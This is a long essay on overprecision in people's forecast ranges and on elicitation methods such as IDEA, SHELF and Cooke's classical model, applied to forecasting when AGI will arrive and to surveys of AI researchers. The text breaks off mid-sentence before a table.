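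Brown's experiment is harder to explain this way. His participants had years of data in front of them and didn't need to rely on a few remembered cases, yet their ranges were among the worst. They may have trusted their own ideas about where prices were heading more than the data. AI forecasters could make the same mistake if they have long series of benchmark results but also a convincing story about the next breakthrough.

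### Preferring an informative answer

People may also give narrow ranges because wide ones are of little use to the listener. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) compare two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second range includes the price, but many people would still think the first was better. They credit Yaniv and Foster with showing that people care about both accuracy and informativeness when they give ranges and when they judge them.

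Dorst and Mandelkern argue that the evidence for overconfidence is weak, mainly because people asked for a range make a guess, as they would in conversation, and give little weight to the unfamiliar phrase "90% confidence interval". They model the value of a guess as its probability multiplied by Jʳ, where r is the share of possible answers it rules out and J measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of becoming mayor, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe" is worth 0.45 × J^(2/3) and "Joe or Don" is worth 0.80 × J^(1/3), so "Joe" is the better guess once J exceeds about 6. In their simulations, people with perfectly calibrated beliefs start to give ranges that are too narrow at a J of only 3 or 4.

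The account explains why the requested confidence level hardly matters, why people expect their own 90% ranges to fail, and why results differ between two ways of asking. In an experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people stated a whole range, and 57% when they stated the lower and upper limits separately. A narrow range is more informative than a wide one, but "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million" as a lower limit, so asking for each limit separately removes the pressure to be narrow. The pressure to be informative can explain the 18-point difference between the methods more easily than the remaining 23-point shortfall from 80%.

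Readers of the essay objected that people should be able to give a 90% range when asked, especially for money. Dorst replied that most experiments don't reward honest ranges. Paying people for getting exactly nine ranges in ten right would encourage them to give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The interval score prevents this by scoring each range separately. Dorst accepts that good incentives should widen people's ranges if the theory is right, and that ranges staying the same would count against people's rationality.

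AI forecasters have the same reason to narrow their ranges. An honest 90% range for the arrival of AGI may be 2027 to 2150, but a minister given that range will probably look for a forecaster who offers a narrower one.

### Ignorance that doesn't widen the forecast

Soll and colleagues studied how people handle uncertainty they admit to having. They needed questions with both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, so they asked about quantities such as the income of a random household in a random large American city. They took the true distribution from public data.

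Participants divided the probability among a set of bins. The researchers measured how concentrated the answers were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. They ranked the N bins from most to least probable and plotted the running total of probability against the fraction of bins counted, both from 0 to 1. If A is the area under that line, the coefficient is (2A − 1) × N/(N − 1). It equals 0 when every bin has the same probability and 1 when a single bin has all of it.

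They calculated the coefficient in three ways. The first used the participant's probabilities, and the second used the true frequencies, ranked from most to least common. The third used the true frequencies but kept the participant's ranking, which gives the level of concentration that the participant's knowledge justified. A participant is overprecise if the first coefficient exceeds the third, and half the difference is the average excess of confidence over accuracy.

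A hypothetical forecaster of finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon illustrates the difference. The forecaster gives a 38% probability to a time between five and six hours, but only 7.8% of runners finished in that range, while 57.6% took between three and four hours. The forecaster's coefficient is 0.395, the true coefficient is 0.689 and the deserved coefficient is −0.121. The forecast is flatter than the actual distribution, yet it gives the bins the forecaster favoured about 26 percentage points too much probability on average.

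In the first experiment, 594 online participants answered questions about commutes, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures. About half learned the median for each city before answering.

| Condition | Participants' coefficient | True coefficient | Deserved coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median not given | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 |
| Median given | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 |

Participants who were given the median came close to the true spread and were overconfident by about ten percentage points. The median helped them center their distributions correctly, which raised the deserved coefficient. Participants without the median gave equally concentrated distributions, although they had more reason to be unsure.

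Perhaps participants hadn't thought about what they didn't know, so the second experiment made the gaps in their knowledge more obvious. Some of its 672 participants learned the most common bin for three questions but not for the next three. The researchers also asked for "confidence" in each bin instead of "chances", because people associate "confidence" with their own knowledge. Losing the information made no measurable difference to how widely people spread their probabilities.

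In the third experiment, the researchers gave 960 participants one of two tasks. Half chose which of five bins they thought held the most cases and stated the chance that a random case would fall in it. The others estimated the share of cases in the largest bin, whichever bin that was. The first figure should be lower, because people may choose the wrong bin. Someone who thinks the largest bin holds 40% of cases, and is 60% sure which bin that is, should expect their chosen bin to hold 30% (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15%), since the other four bins average 15%.

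The two groups gave nearly the same answers, 41% and 42%. The second group was almost exactly right about the largest bin, which held 41% of cases on average. The bins the first group chose held only 28%, so that group overstated its chances by 13 points.

The researchers also asked some participants how sure they were of the most common bin. The least sure gave probabilities about 14 points below the other group's, but the surest gave probabilities 15 points above them. The second result makes no sense, because certainty about the right bin could at most make the two figures equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average their two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. In the example above, averaging 40% and 60% gives 50% instead of 30%.

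This is the best evidence that overprecision isn't only a result of people trying to be informative in conversation. Participants filled in bins or stated a probability, so a narrower answer wasn't more informative in Dorst and Mandelkern's sense, and a proper scoring rule determined their bonuses. They were still overprecise. But the bonuses averaged under a dollar, and the participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the cities. The researchers leave open whether experts who assess risks for a living make the same error.

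### Is the bias real?

Some of the shortfall could come from random error in how wide people make their ranges. Suppose a person's 90% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If the errors in the person's estimates follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, or 79% overall. The person would appear overprecise despite having no general tendency to give narrow ranges.

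Soll and Klayman had earlier separated the two effects. They found that variation in width contributed to overconfidence, but that the main cause was that ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been given what people knew. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges at 40% of the proper width would contain the truth 49% of the time, which is close to what most experimenters find. Dorst and Mandelkern cite much larger estimates, in which people would have to widen their ranges by a factor of 5 to 17 to reach a 90% hit rate. Factors that large suggest that errors have much fatter tails than a bell curve. For a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a fat-tailed curve, raising the hit rate from 50% to 90% requires ranges 6.3 times as wide.

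Experimenters could also make people look overconfident by favouring questions with surprising answers, which sensible guesses will miss too often. Soll and colleagues guarded against this by drawing cities at random, and still found overprecision in every domain of their first experiment.

In Moore, Carter and Yang's studies of random events, people expected too much spread. One study used a Galton board, where a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of several bins. In that study, people's ranges still contained the outcome less often than they expected, because they had put the distribution in the wrong place. Soll and colleagues' participants estimated the spread almost correctly on average, though their estimates were slightly too narrow for incomes and too wide for temperatures. Neither result supports the idea that people generally think the world is more predictable than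 it is.

Mannes and Moore (2013) asked people for single estimates instead of ranges, under rewards that penalized errors in one direction more than errors in the other, and measured how far people moved their estimates to the safer side. If an underestimate is penalized nine times as much per unit as an overestimate, the best answer is the forecaster's 90% quantile, which lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median of a bell curve. A person who moves five units is then acting as if their standard deviation were 3.9. Mannes and Moore found that people moved too little for the size of their actual errors. Because people gave single numbers, a preference for informative ranges doesn't explain this result. But people might also move too little because the best adjustment is hard to work out, even for someone who knows how uncertain they are.

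Together, these experiments make overprecision hard to dismiss, but they suggest that the usual 50% hit rate makes people seem surer than they feel. Part of the gap between that rate and the stated confidence level comes from asking for a range, and is weak evidence of what the forecaster believes.

### One-off AI milestones

Forecasts of AGI depend mostly on the kind of uncertainty that Soll and colleagues' participants handled badly. Suppose a forecaster has a model of AI progress that gives a 2% chance of AGI arriving after 2050, and is 60% sure that the model is roughly right. If the chance is 40% when the model is wrong, the forecaster should report 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 40%, or about 17%. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A forecaster who reports only the model's estimate would say 2%, and could do so while readily admitting that the model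 might be wrong.

Practice with feedback helps in the laboratory, but AGI forecasters get little of it. Schaefer and Borcherding trained 22 students over four sessions, and the share of true values outside their 98% ranges fell from 39% to 12%. Weather forecasters, who see outcomes daily, have given nearly calibrated temperature ranges. But in a management game that Pickhardt and Wallace ran with 32 graduate students, calibration didn't improve over 17 simulated days. The students' ranges missed 7% of outcomes when they predicted one day ahead, 24% at two days and 32% at three. If AI forecasters behave the same way, a correction based on next year's benchmark scores will be too small for forecasts about 2050.

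Knowing more about AI may not help either. McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% ranges on 40 questions, half about the industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one set and novice on the other. Experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rates, but the ranges were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. In a second experiment, experts and novices wrongly predicted that experts would be much less overconfident. AI researchers' median dates may therefore be valuable, but their tail probabilities may be no more reliable than anyone else's.

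A run of misses is also harder to interpret on AI questions than on trivia. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that forecasters who get no feedback between questions should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. AI milestones are not independent. In the extreme case where ten milestones all depend on one cause, a forecaster with honest 90% ranges has a 10% chance of missing all ten, compared with one in ten billion if the questions were unrelated. When most forecasters underestimate AI progress for 18 months, as Todd found, their dozens of misses may reflect only one or two independent surprises.

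## Tests of question formats and elicitation protocols

Asking people for a 90% range makes them seem surer than they are, so a better question should remove some of the overprecision. Researchers have tested several replacements, some of which change a single question, for example by asking for the limits of a range before the best guess. Structured elicitation protocols set rules for the whole process, including who answers, whether the experts talk to each other and how an analyst combines their answers. Most trials measured 80% or 90% ranges, so they provide only indirect evidence about 1% tails.

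### Limits before the best guess

Many protocols ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then the best guess. The theory is that this order prevents anchoring on the best guess, and that thinking about extremes brings more evidence to mind.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the effect of question order in three experiments with 550 Canadians and Americans. Participants gave a best guess and a range for percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, or the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the past three days. Some gave the best guess first and the rest gave it last. They also said how confident they were that each range contained the truth.

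The researchers converted every range to an 80% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 and dividing by the stated confidence. A forecaster who gives 2030 to 2045 for AGI, with a best guess of 2036 and 60% confidence, would get an 80% range of 2028 to 2048.

Asking for the limits before the best guess, rather than after it, made no measurable difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or the hit rate. The converted ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments. Average errors in the best guess were smaller in all nine comparisons when it came last, by 7% to 9% overall, but only one comparison showed a statistically significant benefit. The nine comparisons also aren't independent, because each experiment used the same people for three of them. Asking for the limits first may slightly improve the median,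 but there is little reason to expect it to improve the tails.

The rule for converting an expert's 60% range into a 98% range can distort the tails more than the order of the questions does. It multiplies the width of the range by 1.6, but a bell curve requires 2.8. With a bell curve, the resulting "98%" range would contain the truth only 83% of the time, even if the expert were perfectly calibrated.

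### Letting experts choose the confidence level

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared two formats. In the three-point format, the organiser sets a confidence level, such as 80%, and experts give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. In the four-step format, experts give realistic limits and a best guess without a set level, then say how confident they are that the range contains the true value.

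The four-step format suits people who give much the same range whatever confidence level an experimenter requests. They can give the range that comes naturally and then say they are, for example, only 60% confident in it. The probability they state is then more likely to be sincere.

The researchers tested it in two studies of epidemiologists and public health experts, with 21 and 24 participants, and one of 34 ecologists and biologists. The experts predicted disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. On average, their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is 11.9 percentage points too low (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

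In the two later studies, the four-step format appeared to reduce overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-point format. The confidence interval was 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be negligible or very large. Mandel and colleagues' participants also chose their own confidence levels, and their hit rates were similar or slightly lower.

If errors follow a bell curve, a 68.1% hit rate means the ranges should have been about 1.3 times as wide. A stated 1% tail would really be about 3.5%, which is much closer to 1% than the 17% implied when 90% ranges contain the truth half the time. But an expert who is 60% sure of a range hasn't said how the other 40% is divided. For AGI, most of it could belong before the range, after it, or to AGI never arriving, so the organiser has to ask.

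### Probabilities for every bin

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all possible values into bins and asked people for the probability of each bin. They called the answers subjective probability interval estimates, or SPIES. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and the researcher calculates a 90% range from them.

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* reports that ranges calculated from the probabilities people assigned to bins of values were significantly less overprecise than ranges people gave directly. It also reports that this advantage persisted when the researchers changed the total range and the size of the bins, and that people who had used bins considered more values when they later gave conventional ranges.

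Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suggest another explanation. People may feel obliged to put some probability in every bin, even one they consider impossible, which would widen their ranges without changing what they believe.

Hu and Simmons had people make a prediction, assigned some of them to fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They rated their chance of being within five points, then chose between a certain 20 cents and a bet that paid 40 cents if they were right. Across ten preregistered studies, filling in bins usually made people more confident in their predictions and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons also failed to replicate the effect of filling in bins on conventional ranges given afterward.

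Both sets of results could be right. A person who puts 3% in each of several outer bins has a wide 90% range, but may still become more confident in the middle bins while filling in the outer ones. Hu and Simmons avoided using ranges to measure overconfidence, so they didn't show that bins make tail probabilities less accurate. But if people put 3% on outcomes they believe are impossible, their tail probabilities may be better calibrated without being honest.

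The organiser's choice of bins also affects the probabilities people give. People seem to start from an even split across the options and then adjust too little, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts showed it.

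Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2100 or never. Suppose also that their answers are a weighted average, with 70% weight on these beliefs and an illustrative 30% on an even split across the bins.

| Bins offered | Reported chance by 2030 | Reported chance after 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|
| One early, three middle, one late | 9.5% | 20% |
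| Four early, three middle, one late | 18.5% | 18% |
| One early, three middle, four late | 7% | 29% |

An organiser who is interested in the next few years and gives each its own bin would nearly double the early tail. The probability in the tails could still change with the choice of bins even though SPIES kept its advantage over direct ranges with other bin sizes. A sensible precaution is to give randomly chosen halves of a panel different bins and publish both results.

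### Narrowing a range by comparison

More-or-less elicitation, or MOLE, has people compare pairs of values instead of asking them for a number. Welsh and Begg (2018) tested a version in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* in which a computer draws two values at random from a range that starts very wide, and the person says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are. If they are certain, the computer removes every value closer to the rejected option. For example, an expert who is certain that AGI will arrive closer to 2035 than to 2075 eliminates every year after 2055.

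After ten pairs, the remaining values form the range, and the computer calculates the best guess from the less certain answers. For example, if the expert is only 70% sure of 2035 when it is paired with 2075, the computer takes the point 70% of the way from 2075 to 2035, which is 2047, and averages it with the points from other pairs.

Welsh and Begg compared MOLE with direct questions about the minimum and maximum. These limits should contain every true value.

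| Task | People analysed | MOLE hit rate | Hit rate with direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of circles on a screen | 31 | about 85% | under 30% |
| The same task, against repeated direct estimates | 36 | 91% | 69% or 89% |
| Factual questions | 60 | 72% | 37% or 39% |
| Forecasts 7 and 28 days ahead | 158 | about 93% | about 75% |

The first result is limited evidence for MOLE because its ranges were so wide. They started at 0 to 400 and ended 264 wide on average, compared with 72 to 84 for the direct questions. The screen always showed between 100 and 300 circles, so someone who answered 68 to 332 every time would have had equally wide ranges and a perfect hit rate. The best guesses are better evidence, since MOLE's tracked the real number of circles and the direct ones didn't.

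In the second experiment, every participant also estimated the same picture ten times, with 30 other pictures mixed in so that they wouldn't notice the repetition. Combining these estimates gave an 89% hit rate, nearly as high as MOLE's, so much of the benefit may come from repetition. However, the repeated estimates took 17 minutes, compared with three for MOLE.

The forecasting experiment, which is the most relevant to AI, asked oil industry staff in the United States and Britain to forecast commodity prices, share prices and the weather. In the American sample, the price of silver moved so much that it ended outside some people's starting ranges, so no set of answers could have captured it. Welsh and Begg left that question out of the American results and widened the starting range for the British sample. A question about AGI that started with the years 2027 to 2100 would have the same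 problem, because experts could not express a belief that AGI will come later or never.

MOLE also gives no probabilities to the values that remain. It is probably most useful for finding the outer limits of what an expert considers possible, before using another format to elicit probabilities within those limits.

### SHELF and IDEA

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare three established protocols: the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), IDEA and Cooke's classical model. All three collect each expert's first judgements privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior or talkative person. Current advice for all three is to use four to ten experts. Hanea and colleagues recommend choosing people with varied backgrounds, because research has found no correlation between credentials and the quality of judgements about uncertain facts.

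In SHELF, each expert privately describes their own distribution, starting with its upper and lower limits. A facilitator shows everyone the results and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on a single distribution, which should represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the arguments. If the experts can't agree, later versions of the protocol allow their distributions to be averaged.

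IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts investigate the question and answer it privately, often in the four-step format. They see one another's answers and discuss the reasons for them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst averages these final estimates.

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues describe a test of IDEA in which 58 experts in eight groups answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find at a particular reef. The group averages were often more accurate and better calibrated than the median individual, and discussion improved the final judgements. Some individuals beat their group, but credentials and demographic details did not predict which ones.

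There is much less evidence for SHELF. Hanea and colleagues knew of only one study, with three experts, that had checked its results against the truth. The group's judgement was more accurate than any of the experts' initial estimates. Hanea and colleagues knew of no large experiment comparing the protocols.

Consensus has a particular disadvantage for tail probabilities. If one expert in eight gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and the rest say 1%, the group may settle on 2%, and a reader of the final distribution wouldn't know that anyone disagreed. IDEA preserves the individual answers. Its data suggest that experts stay close to their first estimates unless they hear good reasons to move, which should keep dissenters from yielding to social pressure alone.

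The protocols also differ on whether to ask experts for a range around a probability, such as 2% to 20% around an 8% chance of AGI by 2030. For something repeatable, such as the share of patients who recover, data could eventually show whether the range was right. But AGI will either arrive by 2030 or not, and neither outcome can show that the probability was in that range. The guidance for the classical model is not to ask for one. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking anyway, because it may make experts think harder, and then using only the best estimate, though they admit that nobody has properly tested this benefit.

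### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts and gives more weight to those who do well. Alongside the target questions, the experts answer seed questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) say the best seed questions are predictions about the same subject as the target questions. Questions about past values in a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Experts shouldn't know the answers, but they should know enough to give useful ranges.

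An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles create four bands. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of true values fall below the lowest percentile, 45% fall in each of the two middle bands and 5% fall above the highest percentile. If an AI expert who tends to underestimate progress answers ten seed questions on which higher values mean more progress, more than five of the true values will probably fall in the top two bands.

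| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Seeds out of ten | Observed share × ln(observed / expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 5% | 1 | 0.069 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 45% | 3 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 45% | 3 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 5% | 3 | 0.538 |

The last column adds up to 0.364, and multiplying that by twice the number of seeds gives 7.27. If the expert were calibrated and the seeds independent, this figure would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and would be 7.27 or more about 6.4% of the time. That p-value, 0.064, is the expert's statistical accuracy score. Higher scores are better, and analysts often treat anything above 0.05 as acceptable.

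So this expert passes, even though their 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. A simple count of misses would have been stricter, since a calibrated expert would miss four or more out of ten only 1.3% of the time. With 20 seed questions and the same proportions, the expert's score would fall to 0.002.

The information score measures how much an expert's distribution differs from a flat one over the range of plausible values. For a percentage between 0 and 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. A long tail on one side doesn't lower the score much. In Hanea and Nane's example, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1, because nearly half of the probability lies between 15 and 17. So an expert who honestly reports that AGI could take a very long time won't necessarily get a low score.

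An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy multiplied by their information score. If the expert in the table has an information score of 1.15, the product is 0.074. A colleague with wider ranges might have a statistical accuracy of 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds, and an information score of 0.55. The colleague's product is then 0.46, which earns 86% of the weight and leaves 14% for the first expert. If the first expert gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and the colleague gives it 10%, the combined probability is 8.8%, compared with 5.5% under equal weights. Analysts usually also give no weight to experts below a minimum statistical accuracy, which they choose so that the combined forecast scores best on the seeds.

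The model is not designed for far tails. Its accuracy score depends on how often the truth falls beyond the outer quantiles, but not how far beyond, so it doesn't distinguish a good 1% tail from a bad one. The standard method also ends the distribution just beyond the panel's lowest and highest quantiles, adding only 10% of the distance between them at each end. If the panel's quantiles for AGI run from 2028 to 2100, the combined distribution runs from about 2021 to 2107. This gives some probability to years that have already passed and none to AGI arriving after 2107 or never arriving. An analyst can choose other limits, but that choice then partly determines the tails.

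### The record of performance weights

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. The subjects included volcanoes, ice sheets, airport safety and invasive fish. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the record to 49 studies, in which only 133 of 516 experts passed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. About 95% should have passed if they had all been calibrated. The experts were answering questions about their own fields, so these results are strong evidence that overprecision isn't confined to students answering trivia.

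Combining the experts' judgments helps a great deal, and the main dispute is whether weighting experts by performance does better than weighting them equally. The target questions rarely get answers, so researchers test the weights on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%, using every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have a probability of 0.001. In the larger set of studies, performance weights did better in 42 of 49.

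But performance weights won because their distributions were more informative, even though their calibration was slightly worse. Across the 49 studies, the average statistical accuracy on the held-out seeds was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider this gap small, since individual experts' scores often differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. It may be acceptable to someone who wants a sharp forecast, but the same results slightly favour equal weights if the main goal is honest tails.

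Earlier tests gave less support to performance weights. In one set of tests, Robert Clemen removed a single seed, recalculated the weights and checked the forecast for the missing seed. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke argue that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Each removal favours the expert who gave the removed result a lower probability. The argument is sound, but larger training sets leave very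 small test sets. In a study with ten seeds, training on 80% of them leaves only two for each test.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts seem to be consistently better at judging uncertainty, at least across questions on the same subject in the same study.

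### Objections to seed questions

Critics object that ten or so seeds are too few. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten seeds and differ only in four of their medians. One expert's four medians exactly match the true values, which lowers that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39 because the method counts an exact match as falling in the band below the median. In a study of sea level rise with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues found that seven experts could each go from no weight to all of the weight, depending on which 13 seeds were used.

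Defenders of the score reply that it only needs to separate good experts from terrible ones. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between good scores, and recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. This only partly answers the objection, because the weights still depend on those small differences unless the analyst intervenes.

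Seeds may also not be relevant to the target questions. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about what makes a good seed, or how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects, but they argue that without seeds there is almost no way to validate the forecasts. Even when performance weights don't help, seeds show which combination of forecasts did best on questions with known answers. This is a good reason to include seeds, but a weaker reason to let them determine the weights.

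Seed questions also take time for analysts to write and experts to answer. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights can improve IDEA's results but don't always, and they leave it to decision-makers to judge whether the effort is worthwhile. For an AI forecast that could influence billions of dollars of spending, paying ten experts for an extra half-day would be a small expense.

### A protocol for an AI milestone

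An organiser could combine the more promising parts of these methods to forecast AGI. About 20 questions a day is a reasonable workload for IDEA, so a one-day workshop could include 15 seed questions and five target questions.

The panel should include people who study how technologies spread, as well as AI researchers. Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose combining the judgements of technical experts with those of experts on adoption and public policy. In their pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This is probably an improvement, because the ranges in technology forecasts have so often been too narrow, although wider ranges aren't necessarily better calibrated.

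The seeds should cover different parts of the path to AGI.

| Possible seed | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on a named benchmark in six months | Progress in AI abilities | Scores can rise quickly without a similar gain in general ability |
| An AI company's revenue next quarter | Demand for AI | Prices and large contracts affect it |
| The share of firms using AI in the next official survey | Adoption | It depends on how the survey defines use |
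| The spread of an older technology over 20 years | Change over decades | Experts may remember the answer, and AI may spread differently |

Benchmarks with scores near 100% make poor seeds because they leave little room for an upper tail. The organiser should also avoid using 15 seeds that all depend on the next generation of models. If ten seeds share a single cause, even a calibrated expert can miss all ten in the same direction. The classical model would then give that expert a statistical accuracy below one in a trillion, and no weight.

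The classical model requires a 95% quantile for the date AGI arrives, and an expert who thinks there is a 20% chance it never arrives can't give one. The organiser should therefore first ask for the probability that AGI arrives before 2100. The expert could then assume that it does, give a range in the four-step format, and divide the probability outside that range between earlier and later years.

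Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they give a 10% chance that it arrives before 2032, 60% that it arrives between 2032 and 2055, and 30% that it arrives later. Together, these answers imply an 8% chance of AGI before 2032 and a 44% chance that it comes after 2055 or never. The facilitator should also ask directly for the chance of AGI before 2032. If the expert says 3%, the facilitator can point out the conflict and let them decide which answer they believe. The experts would then discuss their reasons and answer again in private, as in the IDEA protocol.

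The organiser should publish the results with both equal and performance weights. Given the record on calibration, equal weights seem the better default for the tails. The seed questions would still help measure how much to widen the combined range and identify experts whose ranges almost never contain the true value.

AI risk researchers have begun to use structured elicitation. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in which experts used information from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, to estimate probabilities for a risk model. They considered the method promising but in need of improvement. The experts in this study interpreted benchmark results as evidence, but future results could be used as seed questions to test the experts themselves.

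A good score on seed questions that resolve within a year may be weak evidence of accuracy on questions about 2050. An expert can forecast next quarter's revenue well by extending a recent trend, but the tails of an AGI forecast depend mostly on whether such trends break. Forecast ranges also tend to miss the true value more often at longer horizons, as they did in the management game.

An organiser could partly measure how accuracy changes with the forecast period by using seed questions that resolve after three months, one year and three years. If experts' ranges contain the answer 85% of the time at three months, 75% at one year and 60% at three years, their ranges for 2050 need more widening than the three-month results suggest. But the organiser would still have to extrapolate from three years to more than 20. The seed questions about older technologies cover longer periods, but an expert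 who judges the spread of electric motors well may have no special insight into machines that could help to build their own successors.

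## Surveys of AI researchers and how wording moves the tails

A workshop with seed questions occupies about ten experts for a day. A survey can reach thousands of AI researchers, but they answer quickly, without training or feedback, so the wording of each question matters more. In the longest-running series of these surveys, the organisers tested the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question.

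Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

### Who answered, and which question they got

In 2022, the organisers wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, they added four more venues, wrote to every author whose address they could find and offered each $50. Grace and colleagues report response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 15% with 4% in a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues.

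The respondents were slightly unrepresentative. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If industry researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, the survey understates the early tail. Grace and colleagues found few links between background and forecasts, although people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

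The organisers randomly assigned half of the respondents to each of two wordings, so an unrepresentative sample can't explain a difference between the two groups' answers. The fixed-probabilities wording asks how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The fixed-years wording asks for the chance that the milestone happens within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents kept the same wording throughout the survey. The organisers then discarded about 8% of the answers about milestones, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative distribution. This could have made the groups slightly less comparable.

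### The 2023 answers side by side

The survey describes human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines can do every task without help, better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and at lower cost than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023. Cells are blank where the group had no median answer for that date.

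| Years after 2023 | HLMI, fixed probabilities | HLMI, fixed years | FAOL, fixed probabilities | FAOL, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | | | |
| 10 | | 10% | | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | | 2% |
| 40 | | 50% | 10% | |
| 50 | 90% | | | 10% |
| 70 | | | 50% | |
| 100 | | | 90% | |

The fixed-years question about HLMI stops at 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the 2016 survey. The organisers kept the mistake so that they could compare editions.

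The 20-year row lets us compare the two wordings directly for HLMI. The group given the fixed-years wording (837 people) gave a 30% chance by 2043, and the other group (875 people) gave 50%. With groups this large, the difference is unlikely to be random, and the fixed-years wording also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

Comparing the tails requires an assumption about the years between the answers. If probability builds up evenly between them, and from zero in 2023, the two wordings imply these tails:

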